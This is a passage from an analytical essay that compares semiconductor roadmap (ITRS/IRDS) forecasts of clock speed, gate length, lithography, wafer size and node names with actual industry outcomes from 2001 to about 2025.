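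Even a careful reader might not have predicted that power would stop clock speeds from rising. The main message of the ITRS design chapter was that the cost of designing chips was the greatest threat to continued progress. The chapter listed power second among five broad challenges and called the first, designers' productivity, by far the most massive and critical. Power management was also one of more than two dozen "grand challenges" in the executive summary for the years to 2007, but it was listed under cost-effective manufacturing instead of performance.

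### How later editions revised the clock

In October 2004, Intel canceled a 4 GHz version of the Pentium 4 that it had planned to sell. A reader might expect the next full edition of the roadmap to be more cautious. Instead, the projections for 2016 changed like this:

| Projection for 2016 | 2001 edition | 2005 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Clock frequency (GHz) | 28.8 | 39.7 |
| Supply voltage (volts) | 0.4 | 0.8 |
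| Allowed power (watts) | 288 | 198 |
| Transistors on a large processor (billions) | 8.8 | 8.8 |

The higher clock came mostly from a change in the assumed stage length. The 2001 edition had treated 14 to 16 gate delays as a practical minimum, but the 2005 model used 12. That change alone raised the clock by a third. The 2005 edition projected that clocks would grow by 17.2% a year through 2020, in line with transistor speed, and reach 73 GHz.

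These revisions conflict. Doubling the voltage quadruples switching power, and the higher clock adds another 38%, so the same circuits would use about 5.5 times as much power as under the 2001 projections. But the allowed power had fallen by almost a third. Three rows of the published tables were enough to show that, unless designers found large savings elsewhere, the ratio of the power a chip would need to the power it was allowed had grown about eightfold in four years.

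An even simpler check was to compare an edition's projection for its own year of publication with real products, which tests whether its model was calibrated to them. The 2001 edition's figure for 2001 was 16% too low. The 2005 edition clearly failed the test, projecting 5.2 GHz for 2005, 37% above the 3.8 GHz of Intel's fastest desktop processor that year.

The 2003 edition was not meaningfully more cautious about clock speeds. According to ITRS (2003), the design group was again responsible for the models of clock frequency and power. The 2003 and 2005 editions both gave four reasons for a slowdown in clock growth, one more than the 2001 edition, but none of the four was a general limit on the chip's power.

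The design group added that limit in 2007. By then, processor makers had settled on a maximum of about 120 watts because of packaging costs, cooling costs and reliability concerns. The group restarted its clock model at 4.7 GHz for 2007, about half the 2005 edition's projection for that year. It also cut long-term growth to about 8% a year, citing the recent slowdown in actual clock speeds and the need to keep a chip within 200 watts. It left projected growth in transistor speed at 17% a year, about twice the new rate for clocks.

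At 8% a year, 4.7 GHz becomes about 9.4 GHz in 2016. This was much closer to the actual speeds than 39.7 GHz, but still more than twice the speed of the desktop processors that arrived. By the 2011 edition, the group had cut the growth rate again, to about 4% a year, at which doubling takes almost 18 years. It had also changed how it measured clock frequency, so the frequencies are hard to compare across editions, though the growth rates are probably comparable.

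The group knew in 2007 that even 8% was too high. In a footnote to the 2013 paper, Kahng recalls the fear that a flat clock would stall innovation elsewhere and explains how the group made the power figures work. It assumed that switching activity, the α in the power formula, would fall by 5% a year, so circuits would switch 37% less often after nine years. But with the clock rising by 8% a year, switching power would still rise by 2.6% a year, so the model needed another saving, such as a lower voltage.

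Kahng's account suggests that the growth rate came first and the activity assumption followed, though the assumption had some basis, since designers were learning to shut down idle parts of a chip. The 2007 tables showed that clock growth had slowed to 8%, but not that the people who chose this number were already seeing clock speeds flatten.

### Were these only targets?

The obvious defense of the roadmap is that these numbers were targets. Kahng told students in 2002 that the roadmap "sets requirements" for the industry's suppliers. *The ITRS MPU and SOC System Drivers*, a later paper on the processor models, likewise says that its models determine requirements for transistors, wiring, testing and design. If the design group had published a flat clock speed, suppliers in these fields might have relaxed their plans, which the top-down incentive was meant to prevent. On this view, 28.8 GHz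 was the speed processors could reach if designers closed the power gap, and the number never applied because they didn't close it.

This is a reasonable reading of the distant years. The 2001 edition acknowledged the gap and warned readers not to treat any entry as certain.

It works less well for the clock row than for most others. The roadmap's premise was that the cost per function would keep falling, which requires more transistors for the same money but not a 28.8 GHz clock. The design group had also already lowered its clock projection once, when it decided that pipeline stages could not keep getting shorter, so it could have adjusted the row for the limits of cooling too. And the 2001 and 2005 executive summaries both describe these rows as meant to "forecast" the maximum frequency trends.

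The near-term entries are the hardest to defend. A value for 2016 can be a challenge to researchers, but the 2005 edition's value of 5.2 GHz for 2005 left them no time to respond. The reasons given for the 2007 revision also suggest that the values were forecasts. The design group cited slowing clocks in real products, which is a reason to change a forecast but not by itself a reason to change a statement of what the industry needs.

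The 2001 edition's tables missed the stall, although its text came close to predicting it. The 2005 edition was worse because its tables projected faster growth after clocks had already stopped rising, and did so from a starting point that no desktop processor had reached. This fits the earlier definition of a masked stall. The 2007 edition ended most of the masking about three years after the stall began, but its projected 8% growth rate still masked part of the stall.

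A researcher with the forum name sebnickel later noticed how sharply the roadmap had changed in 2007 and asked several people in the industry whether earlier editions had failed to predict the end of faster clocks, or had just set aggressive targets until defeat became inevitable. The researcher dated the voltage revision to 2007 as well, but most of it was already in the 2005 tables. Most replies dealt with the physics. Only Robert Dennard, the lead author of the 1974 paper on scaling, addressed the question, and he declined to choose. He wrote that he could not comment on "wishful thinking vs hard facts" and that predicting the future is difficult. He added that "betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game", and that Texas Instruments had quit too early.

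Dennard's answer explains why sensible people might have kept the optimistic numbers. As sebnickel pointed out, the best bet depends on the payoffs as well as the odds. A supplier in 2001 that thought clocks had a 70% chance of stalling within five years might still have prepared for 10 GHz, if it would lose the whole market by being unprepared but waste one project by overpreparing. Its plans would then look the same as those of a supplier that expected no stall.

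## Leakage, lithography and wafer size: barriers foreseen, dates missed

The clock tables gave no warning of an imminent stall. The working groups did better with gate leakage, transistor shape and lithography, where they named a barrier years ahead and gave it a date. They also set a date for a move to larger wafers. Most of these dates were wrong, one by as much as 12 years, and the larger wafers never reached production. Yet chip makers kept shrinking features and adding transistors.

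### The 100-nanometer wall

The 1999 edition forecast a "100 nm Wall" by 2005 because the industry lacked many of the solutions it would need for the 100-nanometer generation. The 2001 ITRS forecast it as early as 2003 because chip makers had been shrinking features faster than planned, which brought that generation forward by two years.

One of the hardest problems was the insulating layer between the gate and the silicon. A thinner layer gives the gate more control over the silicon, and in Kahng's slides the 1999 schedule has the layer shrinking from about 2 nanometers in 1999 to between 1.0 and 1.5 in 2005. At 1.2 nanometers, silicon dioxide is about five atoms thick, and electrons leak through it by tunneling. An electron behaves partly like a wave, and if the barrier is thin enough, some of the wave reaches the other side. Each 0.2 nanometers removed increases the leakage roughly tenfold,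 so thinning the layer from 2.0 to 1.2 nanometers increases it about 10,000-fold.

High-k insulators, which have a higher dielectric constant (k) than silicon dioxide, can give the gate the same control with a thicker layer. Silicon dioxide has a k of 3.9, so a high-k layer of thickness t controls the transistor as well as silicon dioxide of thickness 3.9t/k. For example, 5 nanometers of a material with a k of 20 gives the same control as about 1 nanometer of silicon dioxide, but electrons must tunnel five times as far.

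The 2001 ITRS estimated that the industry might need high-k insulators by around 2005. It expected makers of low-power chips to adopt them first, because leakage drains a phone's battery even when the phone is idle. Kahng's slides gave a date of 2007 or later for high-performance chips. The 2005 ITRS still treated high-k insulators as a future technology and still expected low-power chips to need them first. It expected fast processors to keep using nitrided oxide, an improved version of the old insulator.

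Fast processors came first, in November 2007, when Intel began selling processors with a hafnium-based high-k insulator and metal gates. The metal mattered because the traditional silicon gate would have canceled much of the insulator's benefit. The 2001 edition had expected fast processors to have metal gates by about 2007, so its dates were very good for fast processors but poor for low-power chips. As late as 2012, Qualcomm was selling phone processors that still used nitrided oxide.

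The industry got past 100 nanometers without the new insulator by using nitrided oxide and strained silicon. Intel kept its nitrided oxide about 1.2 nanometers thick for two generations instead of thinning it further. Straining the silicon, by stretching or squeezing the crystal under the gate, lets charge move through it faster. Intel was selling strained-silicon processors by early 2004, although the 2001 edition had listed strained layers among the issues for the years after 2007.

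Features kept shrinking. According to industry surveys in the 2005 edition, the half-pitch of leading memory chips stayed on a two-year cycle, falling from 250 nanometers in 1998 to 90 in 2004. The barrier was still real, because the insulator stopped getting thinner for several years and gate leakage added to the heat that ended the rise in clock speeds. But the 1999 warning had been about scaling as a whole, and the barrier stalled only one row of the tables, insulator thickness.

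### A new transistor shape

In a conventional, or planar, transistor, current flows along the surface of the silicon and the gate lies on top. As the gate gets shorter, the voltage on the far contact begins to influence the current path too, and the gate can no longer shut the current off completely. Engineers can counter this by adding more impurities to the silicon. But according to the 2005 edition, the impurities slow the charge and cause leakage of their own, and random differences in their number make neighboring transistors behave differently.

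A FinFET avoids much of this by raising the current path into a thin upright fin, with the gate wrapped around three sides. Every part of the path is then close to the gate, so the gate can still control the current at shorter gate lengths.

The 2001 edition gave two dates for the move away from conventional transistors. Its summary of challenges for transistor design said that FinFETs or similar devices might enter manufacturing by about 2007, while its section on factories forecast the change for around 2010. By 2005 the roadmap described three parallel paths: planar transistors, FinFETs, and transistors built in a very thin film of silicon on an insulator. It forecast that manufacturers would adopt the new structures by 2013.

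Intel began making FinFETs in late 2011 and selling them in April 2012. ITRS's *Lithography* (2013) gives 2012 as the year they entered production, about five years after the first of the 2001 dates and two years after the second.

The forecast looks much more accurate when measured by gate length instead of years. The 2001 edition listed the new transistor shapes among the challenges for gates shorter than 25 nanometers, a length its tables projected for 2007. Intel's first FinFETs had 26-nanometer gates. Intel, at least, replaced planar transistors at almost exactly the predicted gate length, and most of the error in the date came from assuming that gates would get that short much sooner. The forecast for high-k insulators was less accurate by this measure. The 1999 edition had tied them to 65-nanometer gates, but Intel's gates were down to about 35 nanometers when it introduced the new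 material.

The wait for FinFETs did not delay new generations of chips. Intel began selling 45-nanometer processors in November 2007, 32-nanometer ones 26 months later in January 2010, and 22-nanometer ones 27 months after that, in April 2012. Strained silicon and the high-k insulator kept planar transistors improving in the meantime.

### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

Lithography machines print a chip's patterns by projecting light through a mask onto a light-sensitive coating. ITRS's *Lithography* (2005) gives the formula for the smallest half-pitch, R, that a machine can print:

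R = k<sub>1</sub>λ/NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, depends on how wide a cone of light the lens focuses and on what fills the space between the lens and the silicon wafer. The factor k<sub>1</sub> (unrelated to the k of insulators) reflects the quality of the rest of the process and cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure. The table uses a k<sub>1</sub> of 0.28, which the 2005 edition treats as about the best achievable for the 45-nanometer generation.

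| Light | Wavelength (nm) | NA | Smallest half-pitch (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ultraviolet, in air | 193 | 0.93 | 58 |
| Deeper ultraviolet, in air | 157 | 0.93 | 47 |
| Deep ultraviolet, through water | 193 | 1.35 | 40 |
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) | 13.5 | 0.33 | 11 |

In 2001 chip makers were moving from 248-nanometer to 193-nanometer light, and the lithography group expected 157-nanometer light to follow. ITRS's *Lithography* (2001) predicted that such optical methods would last through the 65-nanometer generation in 2007 but could not print the 45-nanometer generation in 2010. That was a reasonable judgment, because 157-nanometer light in air cannot quite resolve 45 nanometers, as the second row of the table shows.

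EUV was one of several candidates to replace optical lithography. EUV light has such a short wavelength that air and glass absorb it, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. The 2001 edition projected that EUV or another successor might appear as early as 2007 and would be needed by 2010. ITRS's *Lithography* (2003) delayed both dates by a generation, the first to 2010, "although more likely later", and the second to 2013. In the 2005 edition, EUV was the most likely method for the 32-nanometer generation, expected in 2013. ITRS's *Lithography* (2007) then extended the expected life of optical lithography through that generation.

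In 2001 the industry's deadline for a successor was nine years away. In 2005 the most likely date for EUV was 2013, still eight years away. A reader comparing editions could have seen that the wait had shortened by only one year in four, which was a good reason to doubt the 2013 date.

The lead times in the notes to the 2001 tables offered another check. Production machines had to be available a year before the first chips, and development machines two or three years before. Production in 2007 would have required development machines by 2005 at the latest, but ASML, the Dutch company that became the only supplier of EUV machines, delivered its first two test machines in 2006. This kind of check can only rule out dates, since going from test machines to volume production took about 12 years instead of two or three.

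As late as 2012, the industry had not chosen a lithography method for a half-pitch of 22 nanometers. *ITRS lithography roadmap* (Neisser and Wurm, 2012) lists the main options as EUV, 193-nanometer light with multiple patterning, and writing patterns without a mask. EUV had attracted the most investment. Samsung announced the first production with EUV in October 2018, and in 2019 both Samsung and the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC supplied phone processors made with EUV. IRDS (2020) reports that EUV was "finally" in high-volume production after being on roadmaps since 2001.

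Much of the delay came from light sources that were too dim. An EUV photon carries about 14 times as much energy as a 193-nanometer photon, so a given dose of energy contains far fewer photons. They land at random, and when there are too few, the edges of the printed lines come out rough. More light reduces the roughness. *The road to extreme-ultraviolet lithography*, published by SPIE, the international society for optics, warned that keeping this roughness below 1.6 nanometers could take a stronger source than the industry was aiming for, and that finer features would need still more power. ASML did not demonstrate a 250-watt source, about what chip makers wanted for volume production, until 2017. The 2005 edition also listed defects in the masks, contamination of the mirrors and the lack of a protective cover for the mask.

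### How immersion and multiple patterning filled the gap

Immersion lithography, which replaced 157-nanometer light, was not among the options in the 2001 lithography chapter. It fills the gap between the lens and the wafer with a thin layer of water. Water bends light more than air does, which raises the numerical aperture from 0.93 to 1.35 and reduces the smallest half-pitch to about 40 nanometers. The 2003 edition called immersion perhaps the most significant decision the industry had to make about lithography. By 2005 the roadmap had dropped 157-nanometer light and ranked water immersion first for the 45-nanometer generation.

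The colors in the tables lagged behind the improvement. JEITA's *WG5 リソグラフィ* (2006), a report from the lithography group of the Japanese roadmap committee, noted that many immersion machines had already shipped, yet almost every lithography requirement from 2010 onward was still red.

Below 40 nanometers, chip makers turned to multiple patterning. In the simplest version, they split a dense pattern between two masks, each with lines twice as far apart as in the finished chip, and print one set of lines between those of the other. Two patterns with a half-pitch of 40 nanometers can combine into one with a half-pitch of 20. In another version, they coat the sides of each printed line with a thin film and then remove the line, which leaves two narrow lines in its place. Repeating the process doubles the number of lines again. The 2015 edition listed eightfold patterning as an option for features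 below 11 nanometers.

These methods kept memory chips close to the original schedule. The 2001 edition projected a half-pitch of 22 nanometers for 2016. ITRS (2015) put it at 24 nanometers in 2015 and 22 in 2017. In 14 years the schedule had slipped by about a year, even though EUV, one of the technologies the 2001 edition listed for making such features, was still not in production.

Multiple patterning, the substitute for EUV, was expensive. Each extra mask adds steps and another chance of misalignment, and the 2005 edition estimated that lithography already made up 30–40% of the cost of making chips. Intel's 10-nanometer generation came several years late, which the company blamed partly on the difficulty of multiple patterning. But TSMC used the method without EUV for its 7-nanometer generation, which reached the market in 2018, so multiple patterning had not reached a general limit.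 The half-pitch figures show that features kept shrinking, but not whether shrinking them still saved as much money.

### The 450-millimeter wafer

Chip makers build many chips at once on a round silicon wafer, then cut them apart. A wafer 450 millimeters across has 2.25 times the area of a 300-millimeter one. Many manufacturing steps process the whole wafer at once, so a larger wafer spreads their cost over more chips. The industry had moved from 200 to 300 millimeters for the same reason, aiming to cut the cost of each chip by more than 30%.

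The 2001 edition forecast high-volume production on 450-millimeter wafers in around 2013, 12 years after the previous change of size. The main technical doubt it raised was about the silicon crystals, which suppliers pull slowly from molten silicon and slice into wafers. It described it as "far from clear" that this process would be economical at 450 millimeters. The 2003 tables had the larger wafers in place slightly earlier, by 2012.

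In 2008 Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to aim for a pilot line for 450-millimeter wafers in 2012. Three years later they joined IBM and GlobalFoundries in a development consortium in Albany, New York. Suppliers made wafers of this size for testing, but ASML suspended work on the lithography machines for them in late 2013. The consortium wound down around the end of 2016 without any member having started production.

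Money seems to have been a bigger obstacle than physics. Suppliers would have had to redesign nearly every machine in a factory for a handful of customers, who would then need fewer machines to make the same number of chips. EUV development was also competing for the same engineers and research budgets.

Lithography also limited the savings. A lithography machine exposes a wafer one small field at a time, so a wafer with 2.25 times the area takes roughly 2.25 times as long to expose. In an invented example, lithography makes up 35% of the cost of a 300-millimeter wafer, and every other step costs 30% more on the larger one. The larger wafer then costs 1.63 times as much (0.65 × 1.3 + 0.35 × 2.25), and the cost per chip falls by 27%. If lithography's share is 50%, the cost per chip falls by only 21%. Multiple patterning, which kept features shrinking, may therefore have weakened the case for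 larger wafers by raising lithography's share of the cost.

Wafer size is the one trend here that plainly stalled. The largest wafers in volume production have been 300 millimeters across since the early 2000s. The stall did not visibly harm transistor density, which does not depend on wafer size, but it removed a modest source of cost savings. A 30% saving from larger wafers every 12 years is about 3% a year, whereas the roadmap assumed that cost per function would fall 25% a year.

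### Problems, solutions and dates

The 2001 and 2005 editions both say the roadmap was meant to identify barriers and when the industry would probably run into them, not to pick the most likely solutions. The working groups did well at identifying barriers. Tunneling did stop the thinning of silicon dioxide, short gates did lose control of planar transistors, and a single exposure with the light sources of 2001 could not print the finest features of the following decade. The wafer forecast is different because 300 millimeters was never a barrier. The forecast date looks like an extrapolation from the previous change of wafer size.

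The dates were much less reliable, partly because a statement such as "EUV by 2010" forecasts both when the old method will fail and when the new one will be ready. For EUV, both forecasts were too early. The machines were about nine years late, but immersion and multiple patterning postponed the need for them by nearly as long. A late solution stalls progress only if the old method fails first and nothing else can be used in the meantime.

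A reader in 2001 would have struggled to judge that second condition. Of the six successors to optical lithography that the 2001 chapter named for the 45-nanometer generation, only EUV went into volume production of leading chips. The list left out immersion, the most useful stopgap. A list of candidates can look hopeless when the industry still has good options, or healthy when most of the entries will fail, so it is risky to infer a stall whenever every known solution is in trouble.

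The obstacles were real, so none of these warnings was simply a false alarm. The 1999 warning came closest, because it suggested that scaling in general might stop at 100 nanometers, but memory makers passed that point on a two-year cycle.

### Whether the warnings prevented the walls

A defender of the roadmap could argue that the trends continued because of its warnings. In this view, the red cells drew research money to the barriers, and if the research succeeded, the predicted stall would not happen. Judging the roadmap by whether progress stopped would then count a useful warning as a mistake.

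This is probably partly true. High-k insulators and FinFETs were both on the roadmap years before anyone sold them, and both solved problems that the working groups had described. The 2001 lithography chapter warned that the industry could not afford to develop every candidate and called for coordination to narrow the choice. EUV needed firms to fund it for many years without a product, and a shared belief that optical lithography would reach its limits must have made that spending easier to justify.

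But chip makers had strong reasons of their own to work on these problems. An Intel engineer measuring gate leakage could see it getting worse without a red cell in the roadmap. The roadmap's guidance was also mixed. It encouraged work on 157-nanometer light and electron projection, neither of which chip makers adopted, and it initially left out immersion. Warnings alone were also not enough, since clock speeds stalled despite an equally clear warning about processor power in the 2001 edition.

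The roadmap's contribution is hard to measure because nobody can rerun the 2000s without it. The practical lesson for someone trying to predict a stall is similar whether it contributed a lot or a little, because a red cell's warning came true only if nobody found a solution or a way around the problem. Somebody did find one for gate leakage, transistor shape and lithography, but three cases are too few to give a success rate, and these were picked because the roadmap discussed them at length.

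### The dates compared

How late a technology was depends on what counts as production. The roadmap's dates required two companies to be in production, but the table uses the first company's date. Intel was alone with FinFETs until Samsung began mass production in early 2015, so by the roadmap's definition FinFETs were eight years late instead of five. The date for high-k insulators in fast processors would also move from 2007 to 2011, when AMD, Intel's main rival, began selling such processors.

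| Barrier or technology | Date in 1999 or 2001 | Date in later editions | First volume production | What kept progress going |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 nm wall | 2005 (1999 edition); as early as 2003 (2001 edition) | – | 90 nm memory in 2004 | Nitrided oxide, strained silicon |
| High-k insulators | About 2005 for low-power chips; 2007 or later for fast ones | Still in the future in 2005, low-power chips first | 2007, in fast processors | Nitrided oxide, strained silicon |
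| FinFETs | About 2007, or about 2010 in the section on factories | By 2013 (2005 edition) | Late 2011, on sale in 2012 | Strained silicon, high-k insulators, longer gates than planned |
| EUV lithography | Possible in 2007, needed by 2010 | 2010 or later (2003 edition); probably 2013 (2005 edition); after the 32 nm generation (2007 edition) | 2018–2019 | Immersion, multiple patterning |
| 450 mm wafers | About 2013 | 2012 (2003 edition) | Never | Smaller features on 300 mm wafers |

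## Gate length and node names: how definitions hid a slowdown

ITRS's *IRC Overview* (2013) has a chart in which the name of the newest processor generation fell from 22 to 14 nanometers between 2011 and 2013, while the half-pitch stayed at 40. By then the name followed its own schedule, and it kept falling while some dimensions on real chips shrank more slowly or stopped shrinking.

### How the names separated from the dimensions

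In 2001 the node label still meant the half-pitch of memory chips. Frazzoli (2020), in *Semiconductor industry now “barely in the 18 nm generation” according to IEEE*, retells the IRDS account of how firms moved away from this rule. Under marketing pressure in the 1990s, some firms averaged the half-pitch and the gate length, which gave a smaller number because gates were getting shorter than the half-pitch. Some later used the gate length alone. Eventually, firms just multiplied the previous node's number by 0.7.

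If a node name is read as a length, a drop to 0.7 of its old value implies twice the transistor density. From 2007 to 2013, the node names in the ITRS chart fell from 45 to 14 nm, which implies about ten times as many transistors in the same area (45/14, squared). The half-pitch fell from 76 to 40 nm over the same period, enough for only 3.6 times as many.

The 2013 edition added node names to its headline table but said they were "for alignment purposes only". The names ran to "1.8" in 2025, for which the edition projected a half-pitch of 10 nanometers. The 2015 edition turned the names into ranges, such as "8/7" for 2019. *More Moore* (2020), the chapter on shrinking chips in IEEE's IRDS, reported that manufacturers still had no consensus on naming. It uses its own notation, based on the gate pitch (the distance from one gate to the next), the tightest metal pitch (the same distance for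 wires) and the number of layers of transistors. A G48M24T1 process has a gate pitch of 48 nanometers, a metal pitch of 24 nanometers and one layer of transistors.

The IRDS also applied the old rule to the most advanced processors of 2020, which belonged to the "5-nanometer" generation. By its figures, their tightest wires had a pitch of 36 nanometers, so Frazzoli reports that the industry was really in its 18-nanometer generation. TSMC's version had one layer of wires with a pitch of about 28 nanometers, which would make it 14-nanometer. The 2013 edition had projected a half-pitch of 18 nanometers for 2020, so its forecast of the real dimension was good, or even a little cautious.

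### Gate length in the roadmaps and in real chips

Gate length is a harder test for the roadmap. The table gives physical gate lengths in nanometers. The last column shows those for the newest manufacturing process Intel was using for products each year.

| Year | 2001 edition | 2013 edition | 2015 edition | Intel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 65 | – | – | 70 |
| 2004 | 37 | – | – | 45 |
| 2007 | 25 | – | – | 35 |
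| 2010 | 18 | – | – | 30 |
| 2013 | 13 | 20 | – | 26 |
| 2016 | 9 | 15 | – | 20 |
| 2019 | – | 12 | 14 | 18 |
| 2021 | – | 10 | 10 | – |
| 2028 | – | 5 | 10 | – |

The 2001 edition of the semiconductor roadmap projected that gates would shrink by about 12% a year. Intel's gates shrank by about 9% a year until 2014, when they reached 20 nanometers, and then by about 2% a year until 2019. In 2016 they were more than twice as long as the roadmap had projected.

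The edition before that had been much closer. It forecast 25-nanometer gates for about 2013, and Intel reached 26 nanometers in 2012. The 2001 edition moved the 25-nanometer forecast up to 2007, as Semiconductor Digest noted at the time. One reason was that chip makers had learned to print a gate and then etch it narrower, so that a line printed at 90 nanometers became a 65-nanometer gate. The 2001 edition began to list the two lengths separately. This etching was largely a one-time gain, but the edition assumed that gates would keep shrinking at the recent fast pace until 2005, and then at the normal pace from a much shorter length, so the extra optimism carried through to its forecasts for 2016.

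The roadmap slowed its gate-length schedule in 2008 and 2009. By the 2013 edition, a 30% shrink was scheduled to take 3.8 years, or about 9% a year. This rate matched the historical data, but the trend was about to slow again. The edition's starting point, 20 nanometers for 2013, was also too low. Phone chips were even further from the schedule. SemiWiki, a trade site, put the gate length in phones sold with "16 nm or 14 nm" technology at about 34 nanometers, roughly what Intel had used in 2007. The comparison is a little unfair because phone chips often have longer gates to limit leakage.

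The 2015 edition made the biggest correction, putting gate length in 2015 at 24 nanometers instead of the previous edition's 17. It projected that gates would shrink to 10 nanometers in 2021 and stay there. *IEEE Spectrum*'s headline was "Transistors Will Stop Shrinking in 2021," and *Moore's Law* (2016) reposted it. The main reason for the projected halt was cost. SemiWiki took the chart to mean that firms could still make shorter gates, but would find the expense hard to justify.

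Physical limits supported the same conclusion. Below a gate length of about 10 nanometers, electrons tunnel from one contact to the other even when the gate should be blocking them, according to ITRS's *More Moore* (2015). Designers then have to raise the threshold voltage to limit leakage, which reduces the current when the transistor is on. Simulations for the 2013 edition showed the on-current rising for a few years and then falling. Yet the text of the same chapter still describes gates shrinking below 10 nanometers between 2023 and 2030, so someone who read only the text would have missed the forecast in the chart.

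Space is the other limit. The 2020 IEEE chapter projected that gate length would level off at around 12 nanometers and gate pitch at 38. Each 38-nanometer interval has to fit the gate and a metal contact about 14 nanometers wide. That leaves 12 nanometers for the insulation between them, or 6 on each side of the gate. Shrinking the contact would raise its resistance, and thinner insulation would let the gate and contact interfere with each other more.

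Chip makers now seldom publish gate lengths, but the gate pitch has changed little. It was 54 nanometers in Intel's 10-nanometer chips of 2019. It is 48 in the main version of TSMC's 3-nanometer process and 50 in Intel's 18A, both in production in 2025 and 2026. The 2015 edition was therefore about right that gates would nearly stop shrinking by 2021, although they probably stopped some way above 10 nanometers.

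### Equivalent scaling

Equivalent scaling is the roadmap's term for getting the benefits of a smaller transistor from new materials or structures. The 2013 ITRS divides the industry's history into eras. In the first, which lasted until the early 2000s, chips improved through Dennard scaling. In the second, strained silicon, high-k insulators and FinFETs made up for dimensions that could no longer shrink as fast. It forecasts a third era, in which manufacturers would stack transistors in layers.

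In Intel's 14-nanometer FinFET process, for example, the fins were about 42 nanometers high and 8 wide, with one fin every 42 nanometers. Current flows along both sides and the top, so each fin has about 92 nanometers of conducting surface. A flat transistor in the same 42-nanometer strip would have had 42 at most. The fin can carry about twice the current without any dimension getting smaller, and designers can use the gain for speed, a lower voltage or fewer fins per transistor.

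In flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, the dimensions even grew. The 2013 edition gives a half-pitch of 18 nanometers for ordinary flash chips and 64 for the first stacked ones. A cell of the same design takes up 12.6 times the area at 64 nanometers, but the stacked chip had 24 layers, so it could hold about 1.9 times as many bits per square millimeter. A label based on length would have made this gain look like a step backward in density. Flash makers now advertise the number of layers instead, and by 2020 they were producing chips with 96.

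The next structure for processors is the gate-all-around transistor, whose gate completely surrounds the current path. HPCwire reports that the 2015 edition expected the industry to adopt it in about 2019, when fins and contacts would no longer be able to get much narrower. Samsung began production in 2022, and TSMC and Intel followed in 2025.

### Density per generation

The 2001 edition assumed that transistor density would double with every generation. In his 2013 paper Kahng doubted that it still did, and that year's tables showed a smaller increase. They put logic density at 4.0 million gates per square millimeter in 2013, 6.4 million in 2015 and 10.1 million in 2017. (A gate here is a small circuit of four transistors.) Density thus rises by a factor of 1.6 with each new node name, although the names, which go from 14 to 10 to 7, imply a factor of two.

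The official targets took longer to change. The table compares the targets for a new generation in ITRS's 2015 chapter and IEEE's 2020 chapter. Both allow two to three years per generation. The last column shows the 2020 chapter's forecasts, which that chapter lists separately from its targets.

| Change per generation | 2015 target | 2020 target | 2020 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip area for the same circuit | Over 50% less | Over 30% less | 20% less until 2025 |
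| Speed | Over 30% more | Over 15% more | 6% more until 2025 |
| Energy per switching event | Over 50% less | Over 30% less | About 11% less |
| Cost of the shrunken chip | 35–40% less | 15% less | – |

A 50% cut in area doubles the density, a 30% cut raises it by a factor of 1.43 and a 20% cut by 1.25. Within five years, the roadmap's goal had dropped below doubling, and its forecast was lower still. The 2020 chapter gave both numbers, so readers could see the gap between what the industry wanted and what the experts expected. The headline tables of 2001 had not shown that gap.

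The slowdown was much sharper in SRAM, the fast memory built into processors. An SRAM cell stores one bit in six transistors. The 2013 edition calculated the cell's area as 60 times the square of the half-pitch, so the cell would keep shrinking as long as the wires did. The last column lists the densest cells in TSMC's processes.

| Year | Projected in 2013 (square micrometers) | TSMC (square micrometers) |
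|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.061 | 0.070 ("16 nm") |
| 2018 | 0.030 | 0.027 ("7 nm") |
| 2020 | 0.019 | 0.021 ("5 nm") |
| 2023 | 0.010 | 0.020–0.021 ("3 nm") |
| 2025 | 0.006 | 0.018–0.021 ("2 nm") |

The projection was good for seven years and then failed badly. TSMC's SRAM cell area fell by about 21% a year from 2015 to 2020, and by less than 4% a year over the next five years. One reason is that designers had been shrinking logic circuits by using fewer fins per transistor, but the densest memory cells already used only one. The 2020 chapter, which came out in the year of the last big shrink, did warn that SRAM was slowing because gates and fins were no longer getting much closer together.

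### From "3 nanometers" to "2 nanometers"

If node names were lengths, going from 3 to 2 nanometers would multiply density by 2.25 (3/2, squared). TSMC says its 2-nanometer process, which entered production in late 2025, increases density by a factor of more than 1.15. Shrinking a length from 3 to 2.8 nanometers would give a factor of about 1.15. At that rate, density would take almost six generations to increase by a factor of 2.25.

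TSMC's number is for a typical mixed chip, with half its area for logic, 30% for SRAM and 20% for analog circuits, which barely shrink. From the 5- to the 3-nanometer generation, TSMC claimed that logic density rose by a factor of 1.6. If logic takes up half of a chip and nothing else shrinks, the new chip needs 81% of the old area (0.5/1.6 + 0.5), so its overall density rises by a factor of only 1.23. TSMC put the overall gain at a factor of about 1.3.

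These two steps, 1.3 and 1.15, average about 1.22 per generation, so the 2020 chapter's forecast of 20% less area, or a factor of 1.25, was very accurate.

The spacing of gates and wires also shrinks less than the node names suggest. In the 2021 update of the IRDS, the gate pitch falls from 48 to 45 nanometers between these generations, and the metal pitch falls from 24 to 20. Circuit area is roughly proportional to the product of the two pitches, so these changes would raise density by a factor of 1.28 before any improvement in layout.

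### Did the names hide a slowdown?

Node names arguably hid the slowdown. Firms kept multiplying the previous name by 0.7 when the half-pitch was flat, when gates had almost stopped shrinking and when memory cells were the same size as in the previous generation. Anyone who took the names as lengths would have thought the old trend was intact.

A defender of the names can answer that judging a process by gate length or pitch alone would miss improvements that matter to customers, who want chips that do more work for less energy and money. They learn from a new name that a better process is available. Intel's 18A, whose name suggests 1.8 nanometers, has the same gate pitch as the older Intel 3 process, and its tightest metal pitch rose from 30 nanometers to 32. Yet Intel claims up to 30% more density. It moved the power wiring to the back of the chip, which made room to cut the height of its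 densest standard circuits from 210 nanometers to 160. At the same width, about 31% more of those circuits fit in a given area. TSMC says its 2-nanometer process uses 25–30% less power than its 3-nanometer process at the same speed.

The IRDS objected to the names for a different reason, which was that they exaggerated how far shrinking had come and so made the end of progress look too close. According to Frazzoli, it argued that if the industry were really about to go below 1 nanometer, it would already be introducing radical alternatives. By actual dimensions there was "still a lot of room to run" in 2020, because the IRDS expected the smallest lines and spaces to reach their limit at around 7–8 nanometers at the end of the decade.

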